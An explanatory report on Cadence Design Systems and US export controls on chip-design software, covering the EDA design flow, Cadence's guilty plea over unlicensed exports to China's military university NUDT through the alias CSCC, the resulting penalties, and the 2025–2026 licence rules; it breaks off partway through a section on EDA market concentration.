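# Cadence Design Systems, chip-design software and US export controls on China

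## What Cadence sells and how US export controls reach it

Cadence Design Systems is an American company whose main business is electronic design automation (EDA). EDA tools are the software and specialised hardware that engineers use to design, simulate and check a computer chip before a factory makes it. Most of the world's chip designers depend on EDA tools from Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens EDA.

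In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to export its products without licences to a Chinese military university, the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT). Weeks earlier, the US government had imposed a licence requirement on chip-design (EDA) software for all of China, then dropped it during trade talks.

### The company and its rivals

Cadence is based in San Jose, California, and has about 13,800 employees. Its revenue was $5,296.8 million in 2025, up 14% from 2024, according to its *Form 10-K*, the annual report it files with the US securities regulator. Customers in China accounted for $680.0 million of that, or 13%. Customers there generated almost the same amount in 2023, but it was about 17% of a smaller total, based on quarterly figures in *China — Revenue* (2026), compiled by the data service OpenCapital. Sales in China fell in 2024 and recovered in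 2025, while the rest of the business kept growing.

Cadence's revenue was $1,474.2 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026), and OpenCapital puts the Chinese part at $189.4 million, again about 13%. Third-quarter revenue was $1.633 billion, up 22% on a year earlier, and the company expected 2026 revenue to grow 21%, according to EconoTimes' *Cadence Raises 2026 Revenue-Growth Outlook to 21% After Revenue Rises 22%* (2026). That would bring the year's revenue to roughly $6.4 billion. Part of the increase came from Cadence's $2.9 billion purchase, in February 2026, of the design and engineering business of the Swedish group Hexagon. AI chips account for much of the remaining demand, but Hsiao (2026) reported in *Cadence says chip design demand is broadening beyond AI* that the company now also points to makers of memory and analog chips, and to space and finance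 firms that have begun designing their own chips.

Synopsys, also Californian and somewhat larger, sells a similar range of products. Its results for the third quarter of its 2026 financial year cover EDA, design IP (ready-made blocks of circuit design) and Ansys, an engineering-simulation company it had bought a year earlier (Synopsys, 2026). Siemens EDA belongs to the German industrial group Siemens but grew out of an American firm, Mentor Graphics. Cadence also names six emerging Chinese competitors, including Huada Empyrean.

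### From a written specification to a file for the foundry

Many AI chips come from fabless companies, which design chips and pay a foundry to make them. The designers start with a written specification of how many calculations per second the chip must perform, how much memory it must reach, and how much power it may draw. Most of the arithmetic in AI is multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running total. An AI chip therefore contains thousands of copies of a small circuit that does this, and one such circuit is enough to show the whole design process.

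**Logic description.** Engineers turn the specification into code, in a language such as Verilog. The code states what number each register, a small store on the chip, should hold after every tick of the clock. For this circuit, the core of the code is one line: the new total equals the old total plus *a* times *b*. The finished text files define the chip's behaviour without specifying its transistors. People have traditionally written this code, but AI systems now share the work. Cadence (2026) has introduced one, ChipStack, whose agents run the company's existing design tools on their own.

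**Simulation.** Engineers run the logic description and a set of tests through a simulator, a program on ordinary servers that calculates every signal tick by tick and lists where the result differs from what they expected. They cannot test every case, even for one tiny part of the chip. If *a* and *b* have 8 bits each and the running total has 32, the circuit has 2⁴⁸ possible states, about 281 trillion, and trying them all at a million tests a second would take almost nine years. Engineers therefore choose their tests carefully and add formal verification, in which software proves mathematically that a stated property holds for every possible input.

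**Emulation.** Simulating a whole AI chip in software is very slow. In round figures, a finished chip runs at a billion ticks a second and a simulator at a hundred, so simulating one second of the chip's operation takes nearly four months. An emulator is a large machine that imitates the unfinished design in hardware. Engineers load the logic description into it, and the machine spreads the design across many special processors working at once. It runs at about a million ticks a second, so the same test takes 17 minutes. The output is again a record of faults, but engineers can also find those that appear only when the chip runs real software. They can start writing that software before the chip exists. Cadence's emulator, Palladium, is the main hardware product in the NUDT case.

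**Synthesis.** Once the logic works, a synthesis tool translates it into components. It takes the logic description, a speed target and a library of standard cells, which are small ready-drawn circuits for one foundry's manufacturing process. A typical cell outputs a 1 only when both inputs are 1. The tool can build an adder from such cells in many ways, with faster versions generally taking more space, and it picks one that meets the speed target in as little space as it can. The result is a netlist, a list of every cell and every connection between cells.

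**Placement and routing.** A placement and routing tool, such as Cadence's Innovus, turns the netlist, which has no geometry, into a complete layout. It gives each cell a position on the chip, then draws the wires that join the cells through a stack of metal layers. It has to balance speed, power and area. Cells that exchange signals should sit close together because long wires are slow, but crowding leaves too little room for wiring and concentrates heat.

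**Final checks.** The layout then goes through a last round of tests, called sign-off. One program checks for shapes that break the foundry's manufacturing rules, such as two wires too close together. Another derives a circuit from the layout and compares it with the netlist. Timing analysis adds up the delays along each path to confirm that signals arrive before the next clock tick, and power analysis looks for places where the supply voltage sags. When the layout passes, the designers send the foundry a file containing the shapes for every layer of the chip. The foundry uses that file to make masks, the stencils for printing circuits on silicon.

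People once did much of this work with pencils and knives. Intel's 4004 processor of 1971 had about 2,300 transistors, and its designers drew the layout by hand. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has 80 billion. Someone placing one transistor every second would need about 2,500 years. Hiring more people would not solve the problem, because the parts depend on each other. Moving one cell lengthens some wires and shortens others, which changes the timing of signals elsewhere. The number of possible arrangements also grows very quickly with the number of cells, and just twenty cells can go into twenty slots in more than two billion billion ways. EDA software starts from a rough arrangement and improves it repeatedly, without trying every possibility, at a speed no team could match. A mistake that survives to manufacture means new masks and months of delay, so a company without checking tools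 would take a large risk with each attempt.

### Software, emulators and design IP

Software and emulators for chip design brought in 70% of Cadence's revenue in 2025, and design IP brought in 14%. The remaining 16% came from tools for circuit boards, chip packages and complete systems.

Customers usually pay for **software** by time, under contracts that typically run for two or three years and include updates throughout. Most receive the programs electronically. A copy is of little use by itself, since most EDA software will not run without a licence key, a code from the vendor. The best public evidence of this is the *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems*, the company's July 2025 settlement with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. Between 2016 and 2021, gaps in Cadence's systems allowed the Chinese companies Huawei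 and SMIC and Russia's Mikron to keep downloading its software after the US had blacklisted them. Cadence had stopped issuing keys to them, so they could not use most of what they downloaded, though they could use some of it.

Customers also depend on Cadence for updates, though losing access to them takes longer to have an effect. An old version still works for an old manufacturing process, but each new generation of chips brings new physical effects and larger designs, and Cadence has to rework its tools to keep up. It also works with foundries on process design kits, which contain the rules and models that tools need for a particular factory's process. A design team that loses access to updates can therefore finish much of its existing work but still struggle to move to the next process. Customers need support as well, because the products are so complicated that a sale can take six months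 or longer, with Cadence engineers helping the customer evaluate them. Cadence acknowledges that many of its customers also use other suppliers' tools, so a team may depend on different vendors for different steps.

An **emulator** is a physical machine that Cadence sells or leases. Cadence also rents out time on its own emulators over the internet. Once a customer has the hardware in its laboratory, Cadence cannot cut off access by withholding a download, but the customer still needs people who can install and repair the machine. The Bureau of Industry and Security found that Cadence staff and affiliated engineers did that work on site in the NUDT case. Cadence reported more than 30 new hardware customers in 2025.

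**Design IP** saves a chip company from designing standard parts itself. An AI chip, for example, needs a fast connection to its memory, and the industry already has standards for such connections. The company can license a finished block from Cadence and build it into its own layout. Contracts normally allow use in specific designs, and some add a royalty on products the customer ships. Of Cadence's products, design IP is the one the company has the least control over after delivery, because a block in a finished chip needs no key to keep working. Sales of design IP grew by nearly 25% in 2025, about twice as fast as sales of chip-design software and hardware.

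### When a sale needs an export licence

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS writes and enforces, are the US rules on which goods, software and technology need a government licence for export. This licence is separate from the software licence a customer buys from Cadence and from any licence key used to run the software. A download by a customer abroad counts as an export, just as a physical shipment from the US does. The EAR also cover re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers between users within the same foreign country.

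An export can require a licence because of the item and its destination. The seller looks up the product's export control classification number (ECCN), a code that determines how strictly it is controlled. Much of Cadence's software is classified as 3D991, in which 3 stands for electronics, D for software, and 991 places the product among the lightly controlled items. Most of the emulation hardware in the NUDT case fell under 3B991 and the design IP under 3E991. BIS controls all three categories for anti-terrorism reasons, and those controls apply to countries such as Iran and North Korea, not to China. Products under the EAR that have no specific entry on the control list are classified as EAR99.

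The controls can also apply because of who the customer is. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that it has reasonable cause to believe are involved in, or pose a significant risk of, activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. It added NUDT in February 2015 because NUDT had used American processors and circuit boards to build the TianHe-1A and TianHe-2 supercomputers, which the US government linked to nuclear explosive activities. Since then, supplying NUDT with any item under the EAR has required a licence, however ordinary the item. The charges against Cadence, for example, include a loan of EAR99 hardware worth $660.24.

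A sale from the same list of charges shows how the two tests combine. On 26 September 2017, Cadence's Chinese subsidiary exported software worth $906,948, classified under ECCN 3D991, to a customer it knew as Central South CAD Center (CSCC). Exporting 3D991 software to China did not ordinarily require a licence, so Cadence could have supplied it without one to a commercial chip designer in Shanghai that was on no US list and did no military work. This sale required a licence solely because CSCC was a name for NUDT, and Cadence did not have one.

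BIS can also require a licence for certain exports without publishing a rule, by sending a particular company an "is informed" letter. It used such a letter in May 2025 to require licences for Cadence's 3D991 software and 3E991 technology when a party to the sale was in China, including sales to the kind of commercial buyer that had not needed a licence before.

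## The sales to a Chinese military university and the guilty plea

For more than five years after the US government put NUDT on the Entity List, Cadence's Chinese subsidiary kept supplying the university under the name CSCC. The details come mainly from the BIS order and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2025), in which Cadence accepts a statement of facts as true and promises not to contradict it publicly. NUDT and Phytium, the Chinese chip designer that took over CSCC's contracts, did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Cadence to plead guilty and pay US$140mil to US for China sales* (2025).

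### How NUDT kept buying as CSCC

NUDT answers to China's Central Military Commission and has its main campus in Changsha, Hunan province. CSCC had been a Cadence customer since at least 2002. When BIS listed NUDT on 18 February 2015 over its TianHe supercomputers, Cadence's export control officer warned staff by email the same day that sales to the university now needed export licences. Cadence kept selling to CSCC without licences. BIS did not add CSCC to the list as an alias of NUDT until June 2022, so anyone who checked the customer's name against the list before then would have found no match.

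The customer's address was also misleading. Cadence's database listed CSCC at 54 Beiya Road, Changsha, which the Bureau of Industry and Security found does not exist. A similar address, 54 Deya Road, is on NUDT's campus.

People who worked on the account knew who the customer was. In May 2015 Cadence's head of sales in China told colleagues by email to write "CSCC" in English and to use the university's name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive". In January 2016 the account executive told an NUDT professor that future projects could use the CSCC name or any other, and the professor agreed to keep CSCC. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the account executive and others also emailed licence keys to NUDT addresses. Some of the paperwork did not use the alias, such as an August 2018 hardware order agreement that named NUDT's procurement centre as a party.

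Cadence delivered the emulators to campus addresses that differed from those on CSCC's purchase orders. One technician who worked on the machines described the site as a "military based campus", and another said it had no email or internet access because of strict military rules.

Until 2019 Cadence had only one export control officer. That officer trained sales staff in China to report warning signs, such as a customer's direct involvement with the military. The system relied on those reports, and three of the people who took the training were handling the CSCC account.

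Finance staff repeatedly reviewed CSCC because of its poor payment record, but in reviews going back to 2011 they never obtained any financial information about it. In April 2020 a credit manager reported that colleagues could find nothing about the company in English or Chinese, and that it was missing from the main commercial credit databases. A finance vice president suggested relying on CSCC's payment history instead. Cadence then exported another $15.6 million of products to CSCC, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. In January 2019 Cadence had raised the question of prohibited users by asking CSCC itself for a letter of assurance.

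### What the university received

Cadence admitted to 56 unlicensed exports, worth $45,305,317 in total. The first was in September 2015 and the last in September 2020.

| Type of export | Number | Value | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware sales | 10 | $21.96 million | 48% |
| Software sales | 17 | $2.63 million | 6% |
| Design IP sales | 7 | $10.79 million | 24% |
| Loans, mostly of hardware | 22 | $9.93 million | 22% |

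Software made up only 6% of the trade by value, even counting two software loans, while hardware, sold or lent, made up about 70%. Price is an imperfect guide to usefulness, and a customer since 2002 may well have already had older Cadence software. Even so, most of the money went on large machines that Cadence had to ship, install and service.

The trade also grew after NUDT's listing. The dated entries in the schedule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) add up to $1.5 million in 2015, $1.2 million in 2016, $4.5 million in 2017, $7.3 million in 2018, $12.3 million in 2019 and $18.5 million in roughly the first eight months of 2020. A 2019 sales plan promised the customer strong support on a 7-nanometre project, which was advanced chip technology at the time. BIS did not identify any finished chip that NUDT designed with these tools, but it cited press reports that Phytium had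 used American EDA tools to design chips for a military supercomputer that models hypersonic flight.

Official sources differ on the number of exports. The U.S. Department of Justice's press release, *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*, gives the number as at least 59. The plea agreement and the BIS schedule both itemise 56, which makes 56 the safer figure.

### The 2020 review and the transfer to Phytium

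In 2020 BIS changed its rules on exports to military users, and Cadence's compliance staff responded by reviewing the company's Chinese customers. They found no public record that CSCC existed. They also searched Cadence's files and found contacts with NUDT email addresses and evidence of hardware on NUDT's campus. Cadence ended the account around 10 September 2020.

Within weeks, the head of CSCC complained to a senior Cadence executive that other American companies were still selling to CSCC, and added that it was "effectively" Phytium. Other senior executives received a translation of the message. In November and December, Cadence agreed to let Phytium take over CSCC's contracts.

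Cadence first confirmed that Phytium was a separate legal company, obtained addresses with no link to NUDT, and had Phytium sign a certificate that it would not use the products to support military items or let anyone on the Entity List use them. But according to the U.S. Department of Justice, public reports in 2020 already described Phytium as a supplier of processors for the TianHe machines. Cadence's own records showed people using both Phytium and NUDT email addresses. When Cadence audited its inventory that winter, the account executive named the same NUDT professor as the contact for both CSCC and Phytium. A colleague remarked that the two were "the same customer" but would need separate forms because Cadence's system had them under different names.

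Phytium was not yet on the Entity List, but General Prohibition Ten bars anyone from transferring an item while knowing that an earlier export of it broke the regulations. CSCC's software and design IP had reached NUDT illegally, so passing them to Phytium between November 2020 and February 2021 was a further violation. Cadence also planned to move the hardware, and in January 2021 an employee estimated the cost of taking nine items to a new laboratory in Changsha, but Cadence never completed the move. BIS served Cadence with a subpoena in February 2021, Cadence stopped dealing with Phytium on 31 March, and Phytium's listing took effect on 8 April.

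In November 2021 BIS told Cadence in an "is informed" letter that CSCC posed an unacceptable risk of acting as a front for NUDT. Cadence had closed CSCC's account more than a year earlier.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) eventually brought 61 charges, one for each of the 56 exports and five for other conduct. Two of the five concern Phytium, one for the completed transfer of software and design IP and one for the attempted transfer of hardware. The other three cover software downloads by Mikron between October 2016 and August 2018, Huawei between May 2019 and April 2021, and SMIC between April and December 2021. BIS put no value on these downloads. The SMIC downloads began two months after the subpoena, when Cadence was already expanding its compliance staff.

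### Who knew

The criminal and civil cases rest on different standards of knowledge. Prosecutors brought a single count of conspiracy in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Information*, a charging document that needs no grand jury. That count required wilful conduct, which roughly means that those involved knew they were breaking the law. The civil charges over CSCC and Phytium required only "reason to know", which under the regulations includes being aware of a high probability that something is true. BIS can infer that awareness when someone consciously disregards known facts. In both cases Cadence accepted responsibility for what its employees did, so it could plead guilty even if executives in San Jose did not know before 2020 that CSCC was NUDT.

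There is good evidence that staff in China hid this from colleagues. In October 2019, for example, a sales director had an employee recall a weekly email about Chinese customers and resend it without the reference to the People's Liberation Army. The account executive also had a strong financial motive, because commissions that may have come from CSCC made up almost half of their 2020 pay. For three more senior sales managers, the figure was between 0.47% and 1.44%, so commission explains much less of their behaviour.

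Managers outside China also saw warning signs. In August 2016, after Cadence had stopped shipping new hardware to CSCC over a late payment, the vice president for Asia Pacific complained to a senior vice president that the halt was losing business to competitors. He described CSCC as the chip designer for the TianHe supercomputer, the project that had put NUDT on the Entity List. He made the same connection in June 2017 to a senior vice president, who replied, "Cool. We can meet their needs." The Bureau of Industry and Security quotes no mention of NUDT in either exchange, so the exchanges do not prove that the senior vice presidents knew who the customer was. The evidence against the regional vice president is stronger. In March 2016 a sales vice president for Asia Pacific, probably the same man, had taken part in a meeting where a presentation explained that the US had "embargoed" NUDT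 because of TianHe.

By October 2020 Cadence's American lawyers had found the link to NUDT and closed the account because of it, so concealment in China cannot explain the transfer to Phytium. A deputy general counsel supplied draft letters for moving the design IP to Phytium. When a problem arose over machines still on loan to CSCC, the same lawyer asked whether it could affect revenue from a new hardware deal, and acknowledged that CSCC and Phytium were related. Cadence's lawyers may have accepted Phytium as a customer because they believed a separate legal entity and a signed certificate were enough, but by then they also knew that NUDT had received the goods illegally.

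The case became a political issue because of Lip-Bu Tan, who was Cadence's chief executive from 2009 to 2021 and was running Intel by the time of the plea agreement. In August 2025 Senator Tom Cotton questioned Intel's board about Tan, citing the Cadence case, and President Trump called on Tan to resign, then softened his stance after meeting him. The two settlements contain no allegation of wrongdoing by Tan, and they identify the people involved in the sales only by a number or a job title.

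### How the penalty reached $140.6 million

Federal law allowed a fine of up to twice the gain from the offence. Cadence and prosecutors agreed to treat the full $45.3 million as the gain, although that figure is the value of the goods before costs and includes machines that Cadence only lent. Cadence also had to pay forfeiture, the surrender of the proceeds of a crime, and BIS imposed its own civil penalty. Prosecutors and BIS each credited Cadence for part of what it paid the other.

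| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Agreed gain | $45,305,317 |
| Maximum fine (twice the gain) | $90,610,635 |
| **Fine after a 20% reduction** | $72,488,508 |
| **Plus forfeiture** | $45,305,317 |
| **Plus civil penalty** | $95,312,000 |
| **Minus the Justice Department's credit** | $24,832,508 |
| **Minus BIS's credit** | $47,656,000 |
| Net payment | $140,617,317 |

The two credits add up to exactly the amount of the criminal fine, so Cadence paid the same total as it would have with only the forfeiture and the civil penalty. The 20% reduction made no visible difference to that total. The civil penalty was close to the maximum. For each violation, BIS could impose the greater of about $375,000 or twice the value of the transaction. That comes to roughly $100 million if the five charges without a stated value count at the flat rate.

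The net payment was about three times the value of the illegal exports and equal to around two and a half months of Cadence's 2025 revenue from China. BIS could have denied the company's export privileges, which would have threatened its business worldwide, but it instead made compliance with the settlement a condition of Cadence's export licences.

Prosecutors gave Cadence only partial credit for its cooperation. The company handed over damaging documents, presented its own findings and brought an employee from abroad to the US for an interview. But it failed to obtain some employees' communications or to arrange interviews with certain staff in China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. It also received no credit for voluntary disclosure, because it had not reported the violations to prosecutors. The agreement does not protect individuals from prosecution.

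### Probation, audits and the court's decision

The plea agreement provides for three years' probation. Some summaries of the case mistakenly give the term as five years, which is the legal maximum. Prosecutors can seek to extend the probation by up to a year if Cadence breaks the agreement, or agree to end it early. Cadence must also send them a confidential report on its export compliance every year. The first was due in July 2026.

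The BIS settlement also requires Cadence to conduct two internal audits. The first covers the year from 1 September 2025 and is due by 1 March 2027, and the second covers the following year and is due by 1 March 2028. Prosecutors decided against an outside monitor because Cadence had already hired more compliance staff, improved its training and customer screening, and agreed to the annual reports. They therefore rely largely on the company's own account of its compliance, although they can interview its employees about what it reports.

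All of the criminal terms depend on a federal judge in San Jose. Under this type of plea agreement, the judge accepts or rejects the negotiated sentence, and either side may withdraw if the judge rejects it. Public filings up to February 2026 do not show that the court has accepted the plea or sentenced the company. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc* (2025), a case page last updated on 12 September 2025, records only that the company had agreed to plead guilty. Cadence used the same wording in its February 2026 annual report, where it also reported paying the $140.6 million during 2025. The payment does not show that the court accepted the plea, because the agreement required Cadence to pay the criminal penalty within ten business days of signing. Probation starts on the day of sentencing, so its end date is also unclear.

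## The 2025 licence requirement for China and the rules around it

Until May 2025, a commercial chip designer in China could buy most American EDA software without an export licence. BIS already required licences for some of the software used to design the most advanced chips, under rules it published in 2022 and 2024.

### What BIS already controlled

The 2022 exception concerned a new shape of transistor. A transistor is a switch in which a gate controls the current through a channel. In a gate-all-around transistor, the gate surrounds the channel completely, which reduces leakage when the switch is off. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considers this shape key to manufacturing generations of 3 nanometres and below. Its *Implementation of Certain 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions on Four Section 1758 Technologies* (2022) created a new classification, ECCN 3D006, for software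 specially designed to develop chips with these transistors. The software must also be specially designed either to take a chip from logic description to the file for the foundry, or to optimise the chip's power or timing. Because national security is one of the reasons for the control, it applies to exports to China, unlike the anti-terrorism control on ordinary 3D991 software. The United States and the other governments in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on arms and dual-use goods, had agreed on the control in December 2021.

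Vendors may find it hard to tell which tools the control covers, because they often sell EDA software in modules that differ by capability rather than by type of chip. BIS acknowledged the problem, asked the industry which features particularly suited gate-all-around circuits, and delayed the control until 14 October 2022 to allow time for comments.

The second rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), took effect on 2 December 2024. Most of it concerns the machines that make chips, but one clause requires a licence for any design software under the EAR if the vendor knows that the customer will use it to design an advanced chip for manufacture in China. For processors, "advanced" means roughly the 16/14-nanometre generation or newer. The clause depends on the factory's location,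 so it applies if a Shanghai company designs a 7-nanometre processor for a factory in Shanghai, but not if the company designs the same processor for a factory in Taiwan. "Knowledge" includes reason to know, as it did in the NUDT case, so the clause still relies on vendors to find out what their customers are doing.

The same rule added two kinds of design software to the control list. One is for packaging several chips together in a single device, as AI chipmakers do when they place memory beside a processor. The other is for multipatterning, in which a factory prints one layer of a chip in several passes to get finer detail than one pass allows. This lets factories with older printing machines make advanced chips.

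BIS also specified that a licence key has the same classification as the software it unlocks, so a vendor that needs a licence to export the software needs one for the key as well, even if the customer already has the software. If BIS imposes a licence requirement after the original sale, it applies to any later key, and so can eventually disable software that the customer installed years earlier. A key for hardware takes the matching software classification, so a key for a 3B991 emulator would presumably count as 3D991. BIS called this a clarification, but a vendor could previously have argued that renewing a key exports nothing new.

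### The letters of May 2025

On 23 May 2025 BIS told Cadence that it needed a licence to export, re-export or transfer EDA software and technology classified under 3D991 and 3E991. According to Cadence's quarterly report for the period, the requirement applied when any party to the transaction was in China or was a Chinese "military end user" anywhere in the world. The first condition covered the Chinese offices of American and European companies as well as Chinese firms. The second covered Chinese military buyers abroad. A civilian Chinese company's design team in Singapore, for example, could still buy without a licence if nobody in China took part in the deal.

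The letter covered design IP classified under 3E991 but did not mention 3B991, the classification of most of the emulators in the NUDT case.

On 28 May, Synopsys (2025) published revenue forecasts that assumed no further changes to export controls. It received its letter the next day, later than Cadence, and suspended its forecasts for the quarter and the year. Its shares lost more than 10% in two days, according to Bloomberg Law's *Synopsys Suspends Guidance After US Notice on Export Curbs* (2025). Synopsys announced "new export restrictions related to China" without listing classifications. Siemens, which also received a letter, later named the same two classifications as Cadence.

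Cadence then delivered less software to China, and Siemens stopped some sales and support there. Customers could keep using copies already installed on their own computers, but the vendors could not send them updates or patches, as the law firm Kirkland & Ellis explained in *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach*. Under the 2024 rule on keys, those copies would also have stopped working as their keys expired. But if keys last as long as the usual two- or three-year contract and expire at a steady rate, only about one in twenty would have expired before BIS withdrew the requirement.

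At talks in London on 9 and 10 June, American and Chinese negotiators agreed that China would ease its export restrictions on critical minerals and that the US would remove some export controls in return. On 2 July BIS told Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens that the new requirements no longer applied. The restriction had lasted 40 days for Cadence and 34 for Synopsys. All three companies restored their customers' access. Later that month, Cadence agreed to plead guilty over its sales to NUDT.

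The withdrawal left every earlier control in place, including the Entity List and the rules of 2022 and 2024.

### A whole country as the risk

BIS has traditionally used "is informed" letters to warn a company about particular customers, as it did when it told Cadence in 2021 that CSCC might be a front for NUDT. In the May letters, BIS reportedly stated that shipments of this software to China in general posed an unacceptable risk of military use or diversion. Kirkland & Ellis called this a novel use of the tool, though in April 2025 BIS had used a letter to restrict a single AI chip, Nvidia's H20, for China and other countries under US arms embargoes. The May letters were broader, covering general design software that includes tools engineers use for chips in cars and washing machines.

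A letter binds only the company that receives it, so a smaller EDA vendor without one could have kept selling 3D991 software to the same customers. The terms of the May letters are public largely because listed companies have to tell their investors about events of this size. BIS can withdraw a letter as quickly as it sends one.

### What the restriction cost the vendors

The requirement was in force for 39 of the 91 days in Cadence's second quarter. Cadence reported that its revenue in China fell during this period, mainly because it delivered less software, but called the effect on its accounts "not material". Total revenue for the quarter rose 20% from a year earlier, to $1,275.4 million. Full-year revenue from China was higher in 2025 than in 2024, which suggests that customers mostly postponed their purchases. The second-quarter accounts also included a larger item, a $128.5 million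 charge for a contingent liability, evidently the NUDT settlement.

Synopsys fared worse, though only partly because of the restriction, which began and ended within its May-to-July quarter. Revenue for the quarter was $1.74 billion, below analysts' estimates, and the shares fell nearly 35% in a day, according to Reuters (2025). Sassine Ghazi, the chief executive, blamed the disruption in China and problems at a major foundry customer. Futurum Group's *Synopsys Q3 FY 2025* also cites product plans that had not produced the intended results.

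Design IP revenue fell 8% to $428 million, according to the trade publication DIGITIMES. Revenue from design software and hardware rose 23% to $1.31 billion, or about 16% without the newly acquired Ansys. One likely reason software sales grew despite the US restrictions that quarter is that customers pay for software under multi-year contracts, while they usually license design IP for a specific chip. If a customer in China postpones a new chip, the vendor loses the design IP sale immediately.

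Synopsys's sales in China were already shrinking before the letter. They fell 29% from a year earlier in the latest quarter covered by Visible Alpha's *Synopsys to see China revenue drop 16% YOY amid US export curbs*, apparently the one that ended in April. At the time, analysts expected a 16% fall for the full financial year, to $830 million. In September, Synopsys (2025) issued a new forecast for total annual revenue of $7.03 billion to $7.06 billion. That forecast included Ansys, so comparing it with the May forecast would not show what the restriction cost.

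Some of the harm to Synopsys continued after the restriction ended. Futurum Group's *Synopsys Q4 FY 2025 Earnings Highlight Resilient Demand, Ansys Integration* reports that management still saw weak business in China and that the company was losing share to local suppliers where export restrictions applied. *Sassine Ghazi 2026 Letter to Stakeholders* lists export restrictions among the causes of the company's difficulties in 2025.

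### Security measure or bargaining counter

The official reason for the letters was the risk of military use, and the NUDT case gives that reason some support. A licence requirement for the whole country makes an alias such as CSCC much less useful, because a sale to any buyer there needs BIS approval.

But the timing is hard to explain on security grounds alone. BIS subpoenaed Cadence in February 2021, so it had known about the problem for years without imposing such a requirement. The letters also left out emulators, although hardware made up about 70% of the illegal trade with NUDT by value. And BIS dropped the requirement after 40 days without announcing that the risk had fallen or introducing a narrower rule.

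Trade talks explain the timing better. In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for several rare earths, metals needed for strong magnets, and by late May American officials were complaining that supplies had not resumed as promised. Kirkland & Ellis saw the letters as consistent with a wider effort to gain leverage in that dispute, and suggested that BIS might retract them if relations improved. After the London talks Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said the US would lift measures it had imposed while rare earths were not arriving.

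BIS also sent a letter to Enterprise Products Partners, an American pipeline company, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Rescinds Is-Informed Letter Restrictions for Chip Design, Energy Companies*. Like Cadence's letter, it required a licence for certain exports, in this case including ethane, a raw material for plastics, when a party was in China or was a Chinese military end user. BIS withdrew that requirement on 2 July too. Ethane and chip-design software have little in common as military risks, but China buys large amounts of both from American companies.

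Both explanations can be true, since a government looking for leverage may well choose something it also has security reasons to restrict. The security case helps explain why BIS chose design software, but the decisions to impose the requirement in May and lift it in July look like bargaining.

### "Critical software" and the affiliates rule

On 9 October 2025 China widened its controls on rare earths. The next day President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods and export controls on "any and all critical software" from 1 November. The administration never publicly defined critical software, though EDA tools were an obvious candidate. Trump and President Xi Jinping met in South Korea on 30 October and agreed a truce, and the US did not impose the software controls.

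The truce also affected the affiliates rule, which BIS had issued on 29 September 2025. Until then, a licence requirement for a company on the Entity List did not automatically extend to a legally separate subsidiary. The rule extended it to any foreign company in which listed organisations together own at least 50%, directly or through other companies. EDA vendors therefore had to trace who owned their customers as well as check the customers' names.

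BIS suspended the affiliates rule for a year from 10 November 2025. The rule has applied again since 10 November 2026, unless BIS has extended the suspension.

Ownership checks would probably have done little to stop the sales to CSCC, because CSCC was an alias, not a subsidiary. The affiliates rule is better suited to cases where a listed company buys through a subsidiary with its own name and public records.

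### The November 2026 rule on chips made abroad

A further rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. Much of it concerns data centres outside China that rent computing power to Chinese companies. The rule also makes it harder for some chip designers to have advanced chips made abroad. That part applies to manufacturing, not EDA software, and does not change how Cadence's ordinary tools are classified.

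It builds on a rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) issued in January 2025 to help foundries and packaging companies check their customers. A foundry often cannot tell from a layout what a chip is for, so the rule required foundries to presume that a processor made with 16/14-nanometre technology or better is a restricted AI chip for data centres, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff explains. The foundry then needs a licence to export the chip unless it can overcome the presumption, for example because the designer has "approved" or "authorised" status under the rule. Companies have until 31 December 2026 to apply for approval, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), and an applicant may then count as authorised for 180 days.

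A foundry could also overcome the presumption for designers without that status, but the November rule removes some of the ways to overcome it. The remaining ways depend on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent company is headquartered, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026). A Chinese company therefore cannot avoid the stricter treatment simply by ordering through a foreign subsidiary.

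The rule complements the 2024 clause on design software. If a Chinese fabless company plans to make an advanced processor in China, its EDA vendor may need a licence to supply the tools. If the company plans to use a foundry in Taiwan or South Korea, the vendor may be able to supply ordinary tools without a licence, but the foundry may need one to deliver the finished chips.

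## How far chip-design software limits China's AI chip supply

Supporters of controls on EDA software call it a chokepoint, meaning that one government can use it to hold up another country's whole industry. They argue that three companies within reach of US export rules supply most of the tools, that nobody can design an advanced chip without such tools, and that foundries prepare their process data for those companies' products. Customers also need new licence keys, updates and support to keep working. Supporters conclude that a cut-off should slow China's new designs and, in time, its supply of AI chips. The evidence for the early steps of this argument is good, but the last step, from slower design to fewer AI chips, is weaker because China also has to manufacture the chips.

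### Why the tools are hard to replace

*EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026) estimates that Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA together hold over 85% of the world market. Some steps of the design process depend almost entirely on a single one of these vendors. Synopsys has about 85% of the market for synthesis tools and over 90% for timing analysis, while Siemens's Calibre has over 85% of the market for tools that check layouts against a foundry's rules. No other vendor has more than 5% of any core category.

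At 3 nanometres, foundries impose more than 25,000 design rules. Kundojjala and colleagues write that manual design ended with the 65-nanometre generation, about twenty years ago. Replacing even one tool is disruptive because each design step uses the output of the one before. A team that changes its synthesis tool has to repeat placement, routing and the final checks.

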